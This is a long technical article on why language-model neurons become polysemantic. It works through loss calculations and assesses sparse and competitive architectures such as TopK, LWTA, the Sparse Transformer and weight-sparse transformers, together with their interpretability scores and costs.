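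Other people can't check the experiments on this basis, but they can check the calculation that Chen produced to explain them.

### Two meanings beat one

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and ln m if it spread probability evenly over m tokens, including the correct one.

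Suppose a text has four features, A, B, C and D. They are equally common, exactly one is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Given the neuron's state, the model's best prediction spreads probability evenly over the tokens that are still possible.

| Neuron is on for | Possible tokens when on | Possible tokens when off | Average loss |
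|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | A, B, C, D | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C, D | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A, B | C, D | ½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The neuron that detects A is monosemantic. When it is on, the token must be A, but it is off three-quarters of the time, leaving three possible tokens. The neuron that is on for both A and B always narrows the four possible tokens to two, whether it is on or off. It has the lower average loss, so training should favour it, even though superposition is impossible with a single neuron.

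Information theory gives the general rule. In this setup, the neuron reduces the loss by the entropy of its state,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is now the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is on. Entropy is highest when p is one half. A neuron that detects a feature present on one token in a thousand reduces the loss by only 0.008, while one that is on half the time reduces it by 0.69. Many features worth naming are rare, so a neuron can reduce the loss much more by responding to a lot of them.

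Bricken and colleagues extend the point to a whole layer by considering one neuron and the inputs that activate it. Even if no other neuron is ever active at the same time, the model may predict better when that neuron covers several features, leaving fewer features without a neuron.

### One block of competing units

Bricken and colleagues' reasoning also applies to LWTA, though they don't discuss it. The argument below is derived from the same assumptions, not from experiments.

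Take one block of U units and n equally common features, with exactly one feature present at a time. Assume that later layers learn only which unit won. If unit u wins on n_u of the features, the model has to guess among n_u tokens whenever that unit wins. The average loss is therefore

Σ_u (n_u / n) ln n_u

Moving a feature from one unit to another that has at least two fewer features lowers this sum. The sum is smallest when every unit has the same number of features, n/U, and the loss is then ln(n/U).

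In an earlier example with 1,000 image classes and a block of 16 units, 15 units each detected one class perfectly and the last unit won on the other 985. If the block conveyed nothing, the loss would be ln 1,000, or 6.91. The arrangement in the example has a loss of 0.985 × ln 985, or 6.79, which is a reduction of 0.12. If the 16 units instead share the classes evenly, with 62 or 63 each, the loss is ln 62.5, or 4.14, which is a reduction of 2.77.

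A unit shared by many classes could still have a sensible label. If its 62 classes were all breeds of dog, "dog" would describe it well. In the calculation, any even division of classes among units has the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour grouping similar classes. In real networks, though, a unit's response is a weighted sum of its inputs, and one set of weights can more easily pick out images that resemble one another. Units in a block might therefore respond to broad categories instead of mixtures of unrelated things.

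An LWTA winner also passes on the size of its response, which the calculation ignores. Later layers could use the size to tell features apart, for example if a unit's activation were 1 for Korean text and 3 for HTTP requests. This would bring the loss below ln(n/U), but by letting one unit carry more meanings.

### Codes spread across blocks

A real layer has many blocks, and together they can identify far more features than they have units. For example, two blocks of four units can identify 16 features exactly:

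| | B1 wins | B2 wins | B3 wins | B4 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 wins** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **A2 wins** | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| **A3 wins** | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| **A4 wins** | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

The winner in block A gives the row and the winner in block B gives the column. Every unit wins on four features, but no two features have the same pair of winners. The next layer can decode the pair by addition. Each winner adds one point to the four tokens in its row or column, so the correct token gets two points and every other token gets at most one. Scaling up the weights on these points brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

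If the units were single-feature detectors instead, each block would have three detectors and one unit for everything else, so the two blocks could identify six features and would leave ten indistinguishable. The loss would be (10/16) × ln 10, or 1.44, about half of the original 2.77. Mixed units can remove all the uncertainty in this example when the blocks work together.

The grid is also a case of superposition, because eight units represent 16 features, each with its own combination of units. This is impossible if only one neuron per layer can be active, but not if each block can have one. The last MLP layer of DeiT-Tiny has 48 blocks of 16 neurons, so it has more than 10⁵⁷ possible patterns of winners.

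Networks can learn codes like this without any built-in competition between neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present on 4% of inputs or fewer, the network represented each one with a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. When each was present on 5 to 8% of inputs, the network represented only eight features, and every neuron was still polysemantic. Monosemantic neurons appeared only when features were more common than that. Sparse features are therefore the most likely to share neurons, and researchers expect the features in language to be sparse.

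A unit in such a code doesn't have to be polysemantic. If the 16 features were four colours combined with four shapes, A1 could mean "red" and B1 could mean "square". Each unit would then have a single meaning, even though it would win on four of the 16 combinations. An Anthropic essay on distributed representations discusses coloured shapes like these, using examples that Thorpe published in 1989. It distinguishes composition, in which independent features combine, from superposition, and describes a trade-off between the two. In the grid, both have zero loss. Whether A1 ends up meaning "red" or an arbitrary mixture depends on whether the data have compositional structure and how easily the network can detect it.

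### When the argument fails

The argument for mixed neurons applies only when a layer has more features than neurons. With enough neurons, giving each feature its own has zero loss, so mixing gains nothing. No one knows how many features language has, but Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and kept finding new and rarer features as they made the SAEs larger. Some of these may be finer divisions of features they had already found with smaller SAEs. Even so, an ordinary layer is probably too narrow to give each feature its own neuron.

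The equal frequency of the four features also matters. If A made up half of all inputs and the other three a sixth each, a neuron for A alone would have a lower loss (0.55) than one for A and B (0.61). But few features that a person would want to name are nearly that common.

Transformers also differ from the example in that their residual stream carries information past the MLP layer. A feature without a neuron isn't lost, so ignoring it does less harm. But later layers can also use the stream to work out which of a neuron's meanings applies, so mixing features in one neuron does less harm too. The four-feature example can't show which effect is larger.

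Bricken and colleagues themselves emphasise the loss function. They note that under squared error, polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may have the same loss, and that the monosemantic one sometimes wins. One can see both cases by repeating their example with squared error, where the target is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest:

| Frequencies of A, B, C, D | Loss function | On for A | On for A and B |
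|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each | cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 25% each | squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 34%, 22%, 22%, 22% | squared error | 0.44 | 0.49 |

When the frequencies are equal, the two neurons have the same squared error. If A is somewhat more common, the monosemantic neuron has the lower squared error, but the mixed neuron still has the lower cross-entropy.

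Squared error doesn't always favour clean solutions, however. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a small network with fewer neurons than features and no limit on how many neurons are active. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the vector that represents the feature. Capacity is 1 if the vector is perpendicular to all the others and ½ if one other feature has exactly the same vector. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. To minimise the loss, the network gives the most important features a full dimension each, lets less important ones share, and ignores the least important.

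The amount of sharing depends on how rare the features are. In one of their examples, a feature shares dimensions with others only if it is absent from at least 40% of inputs. If features are present on only 1% of inputs, their formula implies that a feature shares whenever its importance is between about 1% and 100% of the level at which it gets a full dimension. So under squared error, rare features still share over a wide range of importance. Even a feature with a full dimension needn't correspond to a single neuron. The network's output is the sum of its neurons' squared responses, which stays the same when the axes are rotated, so the loss doesn't tie features to individual neurons.

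SAEs train on squared error plus a penalty for activity. Bricken and colleagues therefore think that sparsity can produce monosemantic neurons in an SAE even though it failed to in the language model, and *Towards Monosemanticity* depends on this difference. But *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows theoretically that SAEs still learn mixed features when the underlying features often occur together, because training rewards both an accurate reconstruction and a compact code.

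Bricken and colleagues conclude only that design changes can't make a language model *fully* monosemantic. Competition could still make many neurons more interpretable, and it appears to have done so in the TopK model that Korznikov and colleagues trained in 2026. That model's neurons had an AutoInterp score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with equal loss and 0.667 for a dense model of equal width.

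### Toy models with a neuron for every feature

A network can reach a nearly monosemantic solution if it has enough neurons and is trained on squared error. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger showed this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). They used artificial data, so they knew every feature in advance and could count the monosemantic neurons.

The data had 512 features. Each was present in one input in 64, so an average input contained eight. The features present had strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix compressed the 512 strengths into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original strengths using 1,024 ReLU neurons. To test a neuron, the researchers presented each feature alone at full strength, then divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all the features. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above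 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the steps in training) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low rates, many neurons were active for a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Since the loss was the same, the difference in monosemantic neurons came from the path that training took.

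The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum before the activation function. Because the data squeeze 512 features into 64 numbers, every neuron receives a little interference from features it doesn't detect. A negative bias keeps that interference below zero, where ReLU removes it. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started the biases at about −1 and let them rise slowly towards zero. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. Penalising activity directly gave a similar result.

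These networks still had 65 clearly polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. Each was active for most features, and together they added a small correction to every output.

The method even worked to some extent with too few neurons. Starting with negative biases increased the number of monosemantic neurons in networks of every size. It made no visible difference to the loss with 16 to 128 neurons, raised it slightly with 256 to 512, and lowered it with more than 512. The method stopped working when features became too common, with almost no monosemantic neurons left once an average input contained about twice as many features as the network had inputs.

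In a harder task, where the network had to compute the absolute values of differences between features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss. But starting with negative biases was no longer enough to produce these networks reliably, and the biases also had to rise more slowly. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results.

None of this contradicts the argument about cross-entropy, because the main results come from networks trained with squared error and with twice as many neurons as features. Bricken and colleagues also write that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the task Jermyn and colleagues chose, but they give no data for this either. The toy models do show that clean and mixed neurons can give a network the same loss, in which case the training procedure can determine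 which kind it learns.

### Sharing a neuron by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that neurons can also become polysemantic by accident during training, even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and a forum report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens.

The toy network encodes n features in m neurons, with m at least as large as n, and decodes them with the same weights followed by a ReLU. Each training input contains a single feature. The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations.

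At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. The reconstruction error pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes all of them down by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink, until each feature has a weight to only one neuron. Neurons compete here too, but only once, during training, instead of on every input.

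Two features choose the same neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere with each other, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the neuron has a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other. The final ReLU then separates them perfectly, so the error is zero and nothing in training pulls them apart. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, and there are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

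n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a network of 256 neurons and four in a network of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed with it fairly well. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to remove polysemanticity, since reducing the expected number of polysemantic neurons to one would take 16,384 neurons.

The trick with opposite signs wouldn't work in a layer that applies ReLU before TopK, because ReLU removes negative activations. In LWTA, a unit with a strongly negative response can win only if its neighbours' responses are even lower. But the researchers suggest that sharing could be harmless in other cases. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests might share a neuron if they never appear in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart.

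A commenter on the report objected that the result probably depends on every input having only one feature. If features sometimes appeared together, sharing a neuron would cause errors, and training might eliminate the sharing. One of the researchers agreed that the assumption matters, but thought it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The toy experiments don't vary how often features occur together. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Lecomte and colleagues also observed the mechanism in trained models.

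Incidental polysemanticity is a problem for designs that rely on sparsity because, in the toy network, the penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron can also push two features onto the same one. But polysemanticity that arises by accident may be easier to undo than the kind that lowers the loss. The forum report proposes copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the features. The researchers had not tried this. It would also help to know which neurons are mixed by accident but, as the review points out, knowing that a neuron responds to several features isn't enough to explain why it does.

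## The Sparse Transformer: a test against dense models of equal width and equal loss

Anthropic published no scores, dense baselines or models from its experiments with one active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues provide all three for a milder form of TopK. They trained and released 35 small language models, 28 with competition and seven without. They compared neurons from one competitive model with neurons from dense models of the same width and of the same loss. The competitive model's neurons were much easier to describe, at least in a model trained only on children's stories.

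### Eight winners among 8,192 neurons

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where x is the layer's input, V_in is the widening matrix, V_out is the narrowing matrix and K is the number of activations that TopK keeps. The output is therefore a weighted sum of at most K columns of V_out, one for each winner.

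The layers have M × 256 neurons, where M doubles from 1 to 64. K, the maximum number of neurons active in each layer on a token, is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited, which gives 35 combinations of width and K. Every model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, with the same random seed and data order. Most of the experiments use the model with M = 32 and K = 8, in which eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer, about one in a thousand, are active on a token.

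An LWTA layer with eight blocks of 1,024 units would have the same number of winners, but one unit in every block would have to win on every token. With TopK, the eight winners can come from anywhere in the layer, so a neuron that detects a rare phrase can stay inactive on all other text without needing a neighbour in its block to win instead. TopK can still produce weak winners when few neurons match a token well, but a neuron with a negative response can't win, because ReLU comes first.

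A neuron that never reaches the top eight receives no gradient and could stay inactive for the rest of training. To prevent this, Korznikov and colleagues used resampling, a technique from SAE training. Every 1,000 steps, they gave new random weights to any neuron that was active on fewer than one token in 200,000.

The paper describes resampling as part of the training that all 35 models shared. If the dense models were resampled too, it probably changed them little, because a ReLU neuron without competitors is seldom inactive enough to be resampled. In the sparse models, resampling reassigns neurons that detect extremely rare things, and those neurons might also be the hardest to describe. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of TopK and resampling, not TopK alone.

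### Predicting activity from a description

The AutoInterp test used 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model. The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each neuron based on the passages that activated that neuron most. It then used only the description to judge whether each of 20 new passages activated the neuron, as ten of them did. The score is the average share of correct answers, and random guessing would give 0.5.

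| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | no limit | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | no limit | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | no limit | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

This test is more demanding than those used for *DISCOVER* and SoLU because a description has to predict both when a neuron is active on new text and when it is inactive.

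The paper's headline result is that the sparse neurons score 43% higher than those of the dense model with equal loss. This understates the difference, because random guessing would get half of the answers right. The sparse neurons score 0.366 above chance and the dense ones 0.105, a ratio of about 3.5.

An average score of 0.866 is possible even if many neurons are polysemantic. Suppose a neuron's active passages are split equally between two unrelated features and its description covers only one. Predictions based on that description would be right for all ten silent passages and five of the ten active ones, for a score of 0.75. If half of the neurons were like this and the other half scored 1, the average would be 0.875, slightly higher than the actual result. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have written poor descriptions of neurons that have a single meaning. The distribution of scores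 across neurons would help distinguish between these cases, but the average alone can't.

### Weak activations

The test also favours strong activations, because it sampled active passages in proportion to the neuron's activation on them. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for feature A and 0.1 for feature B, and B is five times as common. B accounts for five-sixths of the neuron's activations but only a third of the active passages in the test. A description that mentioned only A would score 0.83, compared with 0.58 if the test sampled all active passages with equal probability.

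The choice of passages matters in ordinary language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features. They measured how well one could distinguish the examples for different neurons or features. The neurons did about as well as the transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations.

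This suggests another explanation for part of the Sparse Transformer's advantage. A dense neuron can be weakly active on a large share of tokens, and a description based on its strongest activations will often fail to predict the weak ones. TopK sets most of these weak activations to zero. Even if TopK did nothing else, the gain would be real, because later layers would receive no input from the zeroed neurons. But TopK would then have removed the neurons' weaker meanings without training them to specialise. One could test this explanation by applying TopK to the trained dense model of equal width and scoring only the activations that remain.

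Korznikov and colleagues also published examples for 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer. For each neuron, they show examples at its peak activation, at about half of the peak and at about a tenth. They report that each neuron responds to a specific concept. One neuron is most active on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson". At about a tenth of its peak, it still responds to phrases such as "learned their lesson" and "learned that".

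Another neuron fits its label less well. It is supposed to detect the punctuation mark before a surprising object appears, such as the dash after "she saw something strange". At half its peak activation, it responds to the word after the dash, but also to "day" in "Earlier that day". At a tenth of its peak, its examples include "that" in "she heard that her older brother" and "it" in "Lily didn't like it". These could be tokens that no neuron matched well, so this one won with a weak activation.

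Examples like these would be more informative alongside a similar sample from a dense model, because neurons trained on this corpus can look coherent without competition. Eldan and Li's *TinyStories* (2023), which introduced the corpus, looked at the first two neurons in one layer of a small dense model. One was most active on pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the other on the action. Two neurons from GPT-2 XL, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, had no apparent role. But coherent examples at the top of a neuron's activation range don't guarantee a high AutoInterp score, since the narrow dense model in that test scored only 0.565.

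A high AutoInterp score doesn't prove that training found meaningful units either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. These SAEs' features averaged an AutoInterp score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. When the encoder directions were random and fixed, about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7.

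This is less of a problem for the Sparse Transformer, because the model does compute with its neurons. But the result with random encoders suggests that keeping only the largest activations can make some units describable even when their input weights are untrained. The Sparse Transformer's average is high enough that training probably contributed a lot too, although the two tests differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare.

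### Width or sparsity

Increasing the dense model's width from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons per layer raised its score by 0.06. Adding TopK at the larger width raised it by another 0.20. By this estimate, about a quarter of the sparse model's advantage over the dense model with equal loss came from width and three-quarters from sparsity. The intervals of the two dense models overlap, so the effect of width could be due to chance, but the sparse model's interval is far above both.

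Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the gain is due to sparsity "rather than width". The comparison can't fully support this, because it doesn't include a narrow sparse model. The released models include one with 1,024 neurons per layer and eight active, but the paper gives no AutoInterp score for it. If it scored about 0.85, sparsity alone would explain the gain. If it scored about 0.65, sparsity would help only when layers had many neurons.

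Each model was also trained only once, so the sample of 100 neurons can show how much scores vary within a model, but not how much they would change with another random seed. Jermyn and colleagues found that toy networks with the same loss could have very different numbers of monosemantic neurons depending on the learning rate. A gap of 0.20 probably wouldn't disappear with another seed, but the gap of 0.06 between the dense models easily could.

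### The cost in neurons

Competition makes predictions worse at a given width, and extra neurons can compensate. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the final loss of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

The formula explains 94% of the variation in loss. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while halving the number of winners, K, raises it by about 1%. Reducing K from 64 to 8 without raising the loss therefore requires about 2.3 times as many neurons.

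That figure compares sparse models with each other. The overhead relative to a dense model is higher, because the dense model with equal loss has only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many as the sparse model. The sparse layer must also compute all 8,192 responses before finding the largest eight, so activating few neurons saves computation only in the narrowing matrix.

The formula is also approximate. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main sparse model, whose actual loss is 1.466. Under the formula, changing the width by a factor of about 1.6 would shift the loss by as much as this error, and that factor is large compared with the 2.3 in the estimate.

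Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons might be practical in larger models. They point to mixture-of-experts models, which split a very wide MLP layer into parts and use only a few of them for each token. These models often have 8 to 64 times the usual number of neurons without a proportional increase in computation. But choosing a few experts is different from finding the eight largest activations among all the neurons, and the formula comes from five-layer models trained on one simple corpus. When Jermyn and colleagues tried simple ways of using sparsity to reduce the computation that extra neurons require in their toy networks, the loss rose substantially.

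Very wide layers also have more dead neurons. Korznikov and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it is active on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. In the main sparse model, 3.5% of neurons are dead. With twice the width, the share rises to 15.7% for K = 16 and 22.9% for K = 8, despite resampling. They chose the main model because it was the sparsest with an acceptable share of dead neurons.

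### Small circuits

If a few describable neurons produce a prediction, a researcher may be able to explain how the model made it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", which the model continues with "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They searched for a circuit, a small set of neurons that preserves this probability when all other MLP neurons output zero.

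A circuit of 11 neurons preserved about 96% of the probability. Setting only those 11 neurons to zero reduced it to a fifth, while doing the same to 11 random neurons made almost no difference. Some of the circuit's early neurons respond to the words "for", "something" and "to", and others to a character's hunger. Later neurons promote verbs, especially "eat". Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

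They then tried 15 more prompts. Counting the first, 15 of the 16 predictions reached 95% of their original probability with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12. But a small circuit isn't always the whole explanation. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after a sentence about a girl brushing her hair, but removing them left 91% of the probability, so other neurons must also be able to produce the prediction.

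These circuits are short partly because the model has few active neurons to choose from. The prompt about Jack has ten words, so with five layers and eight winners per layer, at most about 400 neurons can be active on it. The attention layers, which move information between words, also stayed in place throughout. All the prompts had a highly predictable next word, and the paper doesn't report equivalent circuits for a dense model. The experiment therefore shows that a small number of neurons can explain some of the sparse model's predictions, but not how much competition helped.

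### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the middle sparse layer, which has 8,192. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. When a given dense neuron was active, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the sparse layer's average activity. When a given sparse neuron was active, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the dense layer's activity.

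One dense neuron corresponded most closely to four unrelated sparse neurons. The first responds to "own" and promotes body parts, the second responds to "they" and promotes verbs, the third responds to "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and the fourth responds to "upon" and promotes expressions of time. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern.

The figure of 150 probably overstates how many meanings a dense neuron has. Eight sparse neurons are active on a typical token, so even a dense neuron that exactly matched one of them would be active alongside seven others. If all eight had equal activations, the matched neuron would account for an eighth of the total activation, and neurons that happen to be active with it would account for the rest.

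The same problem affects another result. Sparse neurons that are often active together correspond to more similar sets of dense neurons than those that rarely are. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the dense layer merges features that occur together. But two sparse neurons that are active on the same tokens will have similar sets of dense neurons in this calculation whether or not the dense layer merges their features.

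The weights provide better evidence of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues compared each dense neuron's weights with an average of the sparse neurons' weights, giving more influence to the sparse neurons most active alongside it. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the neurons. Dense neurons seem to combine the weights of several sparse ones. The dense layer is narrower and its neurons don't compete, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the mixing.

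The sparse layer can also be used to test methods that search for features after training. Its output is by construction a weighted sum of eight columns of V_out, and an SAE with 8,192 features could in principle recover all of the columns. The average cosine similarity between a column and the closest SAE feature was only 0.465. A transcoder, which receives the layer's input instead of its output, reached 0.709. Studying the sparse neurons directly avoids these recovery errors, which is an advantage of building competition into the model.

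### Why merging features may not pay here

The Sparse Transformer learned by predicting the next token, so the argument that cross-entropy can favour polysemantic neurons should apply to it. Its neurons are still fairly easy to describe, possibly because it has plenty of them for such a simple corpus. Merging features lowers the loss only if there are more useful features than neurons. Children's stories have a small vocabulary and repeat the same situations, and the model has 40,960 MLP neurons in total, so most of the features that matter for predicting these stories might have their own neuron.

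Korznikov and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues offer some support, because they became more monosemantic when they had more neurons. The dead neurons in the widest models are less clear evidence. The models may have run out of features to learn, but the share of dead neurons also depends on K, so some neurons may be dead because they can't get into the top eight.

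Four of the released models have exactly one neuron in 32 active, with 8 winners among 256 neurons, 16 among 512, 32 among 1,024 and 64 among 2,048. Comparing these four is a better test than comparing all the models with eight winners, because in those the active share of the layer falls from 3% to 0.05% as the layer gets wider. If having more neurons reduces the pressure to merge features, AutoInterp scores should rise from the narrowest of the four models to the widest. If sparsity alone makes neurons easier to describe, the scores should stay about the same.

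The hypothesis also predicts that neurons would be less interpretable in a model of the same size trained on more varied text. The released models can't be used to test this because they were all trained on TinyStories. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the models' neurons specialise in surface patterns of grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions. Abstract reasoning, world knowledge and connections across long passages are beyond models of this size. The researchers propose training a larger version, which would also show whether the high scores depend on the simplicity of the stories.

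### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mainly constrained the weights. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also limited activations with AbsTopK, a form of TopK that keeps the values largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero. They applied it to the neurons, to the values inside attention layers, and wherever a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It usually keeps one value in four, so the competition is far milder than in the Sparse Transformer.

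According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, activation sparsity makes each feature active only occasionally, while weight sparsity guarantees few interactions between the model's parts. Gao and colleagues' main comparison with dense models tests the effect of sparse weights. They measured interpretability by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple programming tasks, not by how well people or language models could describe individual neurons.

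The experiments varied the share of active values while keeping the number of weights and the number of nonzero weights fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between small circuits and low loss, but too much made it worse. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of competition, although only in models whose weights were already sparse. Weight sparsity and activation sparsity also interact. Making the weights sparser concentrated the activity in the residual stream on fewer values and allowed more values to be active before features became polysemantic.

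Circuit size may be a poor guide to how these models work. The forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. Even a faithful small circuit could contain neurons that have other meanings outside the task.

AbsTopK also makes it easy for one neuron to have two meanings, because it keeps large negative values, which ReLU sets to zero in the Sparse Transformer. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool for viewing the neurons of one of these models. The tool labels positive and negative activations separately because both carry meaning. One neuron has its strongest positive activations on the Python keyword "for" and its strongest negative activations on the function "sorted".

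## Three language models that place the competition elsewhere

The Sparse Transformer makes neurons compete inside each MLP layer whenever the model runs. Three other designs put the competition somewhere else. In *TopK Language Models*, by Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), the entries of the residual stream compete. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, by Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues, neurons compete only during training. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, by Schug (2026), a separate gate chooses the winners, so a neuron's own response doesn't determine whether it wins. All three papers present their models as easier to interpret, but only *Self-Ablating Transformers* scores descriptions of individual neurons and compares the scores with those from a dense model.

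### Sixty-four entries of the residual stream

Takahashi and colleagues proposed building the sparse autoencoder (SAE) into the language model from the start, to avoid two problems with SAEs. If an SAE has no feature for some concept, it is hard to tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the model never represented it. SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points also learn different features.

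Their models have 8, 16 or 24 layers and a residual stream of 1,024 or 2,048 entries. At every layer except the last two, TopK keeps the 64 largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The 64 entries are 6.25% of the stream in the narrower models and about 3.1% in the wider ones.

Training begins without competition and introduces it gradually:

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(f(x))

Here x is the list of entries, f is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU, and α falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. A losing entry with a value of 0.5 passes on 0.5 at the start, 0.25 halfway through this period, and 0 once the period ends.

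Takahashi and colleagues call each entry of the stream a neuron. Unlike a neuron in an MLP layer, it is a coordinate that many layers read from and add to. The neurons inside the MLP layers don't compete in this design, and the paper doesn't examine them, so they could be as polysemantic as those of any dense model.

### What the constraint costs

Takahashi and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that TopK "does not materially degrade language-model performance". The table below gives the figures for their largest models, which have 24 layers, and for a later pair they published in 2026. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts as well as if it were always guessing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks.

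| | Dense, width 2,048 (2025) | TopK, width 2,048 (2025) | Dense, width 1,024 (2026) | TopK, width 3,072 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.33 | 11.63 | 11.76 | 9.45 |
| LAMBADA | 38.81 | 35.11 | 21.37 | 21.37 |
| ARC-Easy | 64.06 | 32.62 | 57.37 | 47.05 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.52 | 21.42 | 29.01 | 27.99 |
| WinoGrande | 53.20 | 52.33 | 49.41 | 51.46 |
| OpenBookQA | 25.40 | 27.80 | 31.60 | 34.00 |
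| HellaSwag | 37.49 | 27.90 | 37.39 | 36.66 |

In the 2025 comparison, perplexity rises by a quarter. A dense model of the same width with eight layers has a perplexity of 11.22, so it predicts text better than the 24-layer TopK model.

The TopK model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is 31 points lower than the dense model's, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the benchmark results as "differences of just a few points". Random guessing gets about 25% on ARC-Easy, so the TopK model loses four-fifths of the dense model's margin over guessing. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, it loses more than three-quarters of the margin. Scores on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA hardly fall, but the dense model does little better on these than random guessing (50% and 25%), so they can't reveal much damage.

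Keeping so few entries seems to cause only a small part of the rise in perplexity. In eight-layer models with a width of 1,024, the dense version has a perplexity of 14.67 and the version with 64 winners has 16.13. Keeping 512 winners, half of the stream, lowers this only to 15.81. If the models apply ReLU before TopK, one possible reason is that the stream can no longer hold negative numbers, which would matter however many winners there were. Leaving the last layers dense helps more, with a single dense layer lowering the perplexity from 19.40 to 17.06.

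The benchmark accuracies for these smaller experiments look unreliable. The row for 128 winners repeats all six of the dense model's accuracies to two decimal places, and the row for eight winners repeats those for 64 winners.

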